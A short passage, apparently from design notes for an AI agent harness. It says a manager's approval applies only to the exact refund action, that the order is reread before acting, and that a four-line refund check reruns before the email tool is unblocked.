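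The manager's answer should apply only to the exact action in the message. If the amount or item changes afterward, the harness should ask again. It should also reread the order before acting on the answer. Once the correction is complete, the harness should rerun all four lines of the refund check before it unblocks the email tool.
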